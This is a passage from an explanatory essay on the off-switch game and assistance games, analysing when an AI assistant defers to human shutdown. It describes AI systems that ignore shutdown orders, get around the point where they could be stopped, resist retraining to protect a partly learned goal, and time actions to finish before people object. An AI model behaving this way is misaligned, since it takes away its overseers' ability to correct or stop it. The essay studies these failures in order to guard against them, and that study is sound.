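p × ε₁ < (1 − p) × (1 − ε₂)

If the person never stops a good action, the robot should defer to them even if they catch only one bad action in ten. A confident robot has a reason to bypass people only when they sometimes stop good actions.

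The error rates in these formulas are the robot's beliefs about the person. An assistant trained with a simulated human in effect gets those beliefs from the simulator. If the simulated human sometimes objects at random, the assistant may learn that objections mean little and then ignore a real person who objects only with good reason.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

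Δ = σ² × E[m] − |μ| × P(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of deferring over the better of acting and switching off. The slope m is how quickly the probability that the person allows the action rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore better only if the robot is unsure (σ² is large) and the person's choice depends on what the action is worth (m is positive). If either condition is missing, only the loss from being overruled remains.

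### Refusals that involve no fault

An assistant can refuse to switch off without having any of the three faults. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post, extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the agent two actions. The agent proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. It learns that this action is bad, but the other one might be good and 99 rounds remain. Its best move is to stay on, skip the round and propose the other action. The problem disappears if the person can also say "wait", because an order to shut down then means nothing else is worth trying.

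According to the post, an ideal agent would sometimes act without asking, because asking takes up people's time. When the post's agents disobey, they mostly pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person rejected. This is a much milder failure than pulling down someone's wall while they object.

Whether an assistant defers also depends on what it and the person each know. In the original game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the person and the AI different views of the situation. Counterintuitively, it finds cases where the AI defers less when the person knows more or when the AI knows less. Before looking for a fault, a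 developer should therefore work out what an ideal assistant with the same information would have done.

### With a goal-inference error

The assistant that misread pauses in the wall example was 94.7 percent sure that the person wanted a short wall. At that confidence, it should defer only to people who err less than 5.3 percent of the time. Suppose this person errs 10 percent of the time, and the assistant knows it. By its own calculation, finishing the short wall is worth 8.9 and asking first 8.5, so it doesn't ask. An observer who read the pauses correctly would put the chance that the person wanted a short wall at 45 percent. On that estimate, finishing is worth −1 and asking 3.5.

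After twenty steps the assistant's confidence reached 99.7 percent, so it would defer only to a person who errs at most 0.3 percent of the time, and almost nobody is that reliable. This assistant defers less the longer it watches, although it is still trying to serve the person.

A person can still stop the assistant by objecting repeatedly. If the assistant believes that people err 10 percent of the time, each objection divides the odds that its action is right by 9. If it starts out 94.7 percent sure, one objection lowers that to about two thirds, so it carries on. A second lowers it to 18 percent, and it stops. If it starts out 99.7 percent sure, it stops after three objections. This assumes the assistant treats each objection as independent evidence, which it shouldn't always do, because someone who objects by mistake may repeat the mistake. It also assumes the assistant recognises the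 objection. In the house example, it could misread a rebuilt row just as it misread the broken block.

Higher stakes make the assistant more willing to defer. If the wrong wall meant losing 100 points instead of 10, an assistant that is 94.7 percent sure should defer to anyone who errs less than about 36 percent of the time. That gives some protection against the worst misreadings if the assistant knows the stakes. But the stakes are part of what the person cares about, and the assistant can misjudge them too.

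Making the assistant doubt everything isn't a good solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The assistant's errors are hardest to correct when its list of possible goals leaves out the right one. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a follow-up experiment in which a person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take and the robot decides whether to obey. The researchers hid from the robot some of the features that determine what the actions are worth to the person. With enough features missing, the robot could become confidently wrong and disobey in the first round. Adding irrelevant features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them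 out. A building assistant that knows about blocks but not daylight might have the same problem when a person keeps asking for gaps in the walls. No goal on its list explains the requests, so it may treat them as mistakes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a partial defence by arguing that a robot which treats people's moves as deliberate signals is easier to steer, even if its model of people is inaccurate, because the person can reach every goal with some move. But the person has to know which move to make, and an ordinary user may not.

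### Carey's faulty robot

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the mistake is in the robot's own program. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The person's goal parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates +54 instead of −50.

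The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome earns more than 2, the average is negative however the person plays. Carey then lets the person order a shutdown before the damage happens. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the order when it expects 54 points from carrying on.

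Shutdown works much better when it doesn't depend on the robot's judgement. If separate code carries out the order, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot does something else. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

But the faulty robot may find a way around the point where the person can shut it down. Carey tries to remove its reason for doing so by rewarding shutdown. A large reward makes working robots shut down too, and the average falls to 0. Another option is a reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to get by carrying on. This works if avoiding the shutdown point slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

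The sign error isn't a goal-inference error. Telling the robot the true θ would change nothing, so the reveal-the-goal test would classify the error as a wrong goal, even though the robot was meant to serve the person. Carey notes that a wrong prior over θ causes similar trouble, but that is a goal-inference error. The off-switch theorem covers neither error, because it requires the robot's beliefs about the value of its actions to be correct given the evidence.

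Carey concludes that the theorem is no substitute for a working shutdown button, and recommends a small module that programmers can verify separately. This is sound advice for all three faults, but it leaves open how to ensure a capable assistant has no reason to remove the module.

### With a wrong goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the case where the person's decision is independent of U. Deferring would then amount to choosing at random between acting and stopping, so its expected value could never exceed that of the better option.

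An assistant with a wrong goal is in this position even when the person is perfectly sensible. Suppose its goal is to keep the walls no higher than the last break, and it is 95 percent sure that pulling down the top row will do this. On the same scale of ±10, acting is worth 9 to it. The person decides according to the plan, which has no bearing on whether removing the row would lower the wall, so the slope m in the formula for Δ is zero. If people allow such actions 80 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 7.2.

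Making the assistant less sure of the person's goal doesn't change this. Even if it were completely uncertain about the plan, it could still have no reason to ask, because the answer wouldn't tell it anything about what it values. Developers who rely on assistance games therefore lose their main way to encourage deference.

An assistant with the wrong goal may still have reason to defer when the person knows facts that matter for its goal as well as the person's. If someone shouts "stop" because the scaffolding is about to fall, an assistant that wants low walls has reason to listen, since it can't lower any walls if the scaffolding crushes it. A developer who saw it stop in such cases might wrongly conclude that it defers in general.

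Training may also have taught the assistant to stop when told, as a habit or as part of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training may well produce stable deference. An assistant with a wrong goal could therefore still defer, though not for the reason the off-switch argument gives.

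An assistant with a wrong goal may also be harder to retrain. Hudson (2025) observes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goal, since most goals are better served if the AI keeps pursuing them. To act on that reason, the assistant would have to understand that training will change it. A network that sees only blocks can't know this, but a language model might.

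### With lost ability

The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that chooses the best of its three options. It doesn't cover a robot that can't work out which option is best. Such a robot might stop when told, carry on, or accidentally block the way to the switch.

The assistant might also fail to recognise an order to shut down. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two human actions apart. It obeys for a trial period while checking how well it predicts the person's choices, and if its predictions are accurate, it starts to act on its own judgement. Because it sees the two actions as one, its predictions look perfect, and from then on it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot ignores any later order to shut down, and its check doesn't reveal the mistake.

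Simulated users could leave a chat assistant with a similar blind spot. Suh and colleagues point out that the most common way to simulate a user requires no human data, and *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) cites several studies that found such users wordy or unrealistically patient. An assistant trained with such users may have seen only objections that were fully and politely explained, while a real user types "no" or just starts doing the task alone. Language models can interpret the word "no", so a complete failure to understand is more likely in a robot that has to interpret movements. But a chat assistant could still take a curt reply as a request for another draft rather than an order to stop.

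Lost ability is the easiest of the three faults to guard against with hardware, because a switch that cuts the power works whether or not the assistant recognises an order to stop. The off-switch argument is needed for assistants that could disable the switch, and an assistant that keeps filling and reopening the same hole is unlikely to disable it on purpose.

### Why deference to the simulator proves little

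Suppose a developer runs 1,000 episodes in which the simulated person orders the assistant to stop, and the assistant stops every time. An assistant with any of the three faults could produce this result.

With the simulator, the accuracy of the assistant that misreads real people roughly matches its confidence, so it defers when it should. The assistant whose goal is low walls also stops, if the simulated person objects only when a wall is getting too high. For the assistant that has lost its ability with real people, both the situation and the signal are familiar.

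A better test starts from recorded moments when a real person objected and the assistant carried on. The developer replays each moment, changing one thing at a time. In one run, the objection comes in the form the simulator used. In another, the assistant gets the person's original objection but can also see the plan.

| Fault | Simulator objects in training | Person objects | Same moment, simulator's form of objection | Same moment, plan visible |
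|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability to recognise the objection | Stops | Carries on | Stops | May carry on |
| Goal-inference error | Stops | May carry on | May carry on | Stops |
| Wrong goal | Stops | May carry on | May carry on | Carries on |

As before, the last column is informative only if the assistant learned in training to use a visible plan. The test also needs a distinguishing partner, who objects when continuing would serve the proxy goal. An assistant with a wrong goal could still pass every part of the test if it had learned to obey. The developer would then know that the assistant stops when told, which is useful, but not that it is safe when nobody is watching.

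### Whether training produces the reasoning at all

All of this assumes that the assistant compares its options roughly as the theorem describes. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that it would be very hard to build such an agent with deep learning, and credits the point to Rohin Shah. Shah argues that deep learning searches for a program that scores well, and that this program then chooses the assistant's actions. For the off-switch argument to apply, the program itself would have to represent uncertainty about what people want and learn from what they do. But training only constrains its behaviour on training inputs, and only some of the many programs that behave well on those inputs work this way.

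This is a strong objection to the claim that training in an assistance game is enough to make an assistant safe, but it is not an objection to the theorem.

Hadfield-Menell largely accepts this limit, and in the interview with Filan called assistance games first and foremost an analytical tool. Simply building current AI systems as solutions to these games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, Hadfield-Menell said, because current methods can't track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat. On this view, assistance games are useful for finding out what a safe assistant would need and where a design might fail.

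Others might reply that developers can build the reasoning in. AssistanceZero, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, explicitly predicts the person's plan. But its policy head doesn't depend on that prediction, so an assistant that had to base every action on a stated goal would be a better answer to Shah's objection.

Training may also favour the right kind of program. The building game has too many plans to memorise, and AssistanceZero contributed nothing without its memory, so its success depends on what has happened earlier in the session. That rules out an assistant that builds the same house for everyone, but not one that matches neighbouring blocks or keeps walls below the last break, since both rules also use what the person has done.

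The last option is to stop deriving deference from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five objectives, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible and doing the task, and ranks them so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives defers in the off-switch game, even when it sees only part of the situation. This should help with goal-inference errors, because the agent stops when told, however sure it is about the goal. Shah's objection still applies if the agent learns its objectives through training, because the proof covers only an agent that has this ranking, and a developer would have to find out whether training produced it.

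### Which fault is the most dangerous

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward those outcomes will earn. Better outcome predictions would probably reduce failures of competence. But if the reward predictions are systematically wrong, better outcome predictions could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively and deceive the people who oversee them.

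Ngo and colleagues' argument is convincing for an assistant with a wrong goal. Once it can predict people better, it can predict when they will object and finish before then. For an assistant that misreads people, greater ability could help or hurt. In an assistance game, predicting what an action will lead to includes predicting what the person will do next. An assistant that gets better at this may realise that real people pause no matter which wall they want. If it only gets better at handling blocks, it will finish the wrong wall sooner.

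In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) predict that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They ran language models at least 30 times on each question or task and split the errors into *bias*, which is the same in every run, and *variance*, which changes from run to run. The share of error from variance, which they call incoherence, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

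Long reasoning often means that a question is hard, which could explain the pattern. So Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still more incoherent. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary one, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

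The definition is a serious problem for diagnosing assistants. An assistant might pull down a person's wall in 30 percent of otherwise identical sessions. If those sessions score 1 and the rest score 0, the average squared error is 0.30, of which 0.09 is bias and 0.21 is variance, so 70 percent of the error counts as incoherence. Yet the assistant may have been competently pursuing the same wrong goal each time it pulled down the wall, so a high share of variance is not evidence against a wrong goal. An assistant that freezes every time it sees an unfamiliar wall has no variance, even though it has lost its ability.

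Hägele and colleagues are still right that incompetence can do serious harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts accidents from insufficient ability, missing information and poor testing as a danger separate from misalignment. It cites the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a single missing hyphen in a program that had no goal of its own.

The harm a fault does depends on how often it occurs and how long it lasts before someone stops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assistant gets stuck in 10 of every 200 sessions and people notice within a minute, while another pursues a wrong goal in only one of every 200 but goes unnoticed for an hour. Over 200 sessions, the first causes up to 10 minutes of trouble and the second causes 60. But if the assistants were driving cars on a motorway, a minute would be far too long to be stuck, and the first would be the more dangerous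 one.

For an assistant that writes letters or builds houses, a wrong goal is the greater worry. An assistant with a wrong goal can seem to do good work for a long time, the person's objections give it no reason to change, and greater ability makes the problem worse. A goal-inference error is dangerous mainly when the assistant becomes too confident to respond to objections, or acts before anyone can object. Which fault does the most harm in practice also depends on how common each one is, and the studies of assistants with real people haven't distinguished between the faults.
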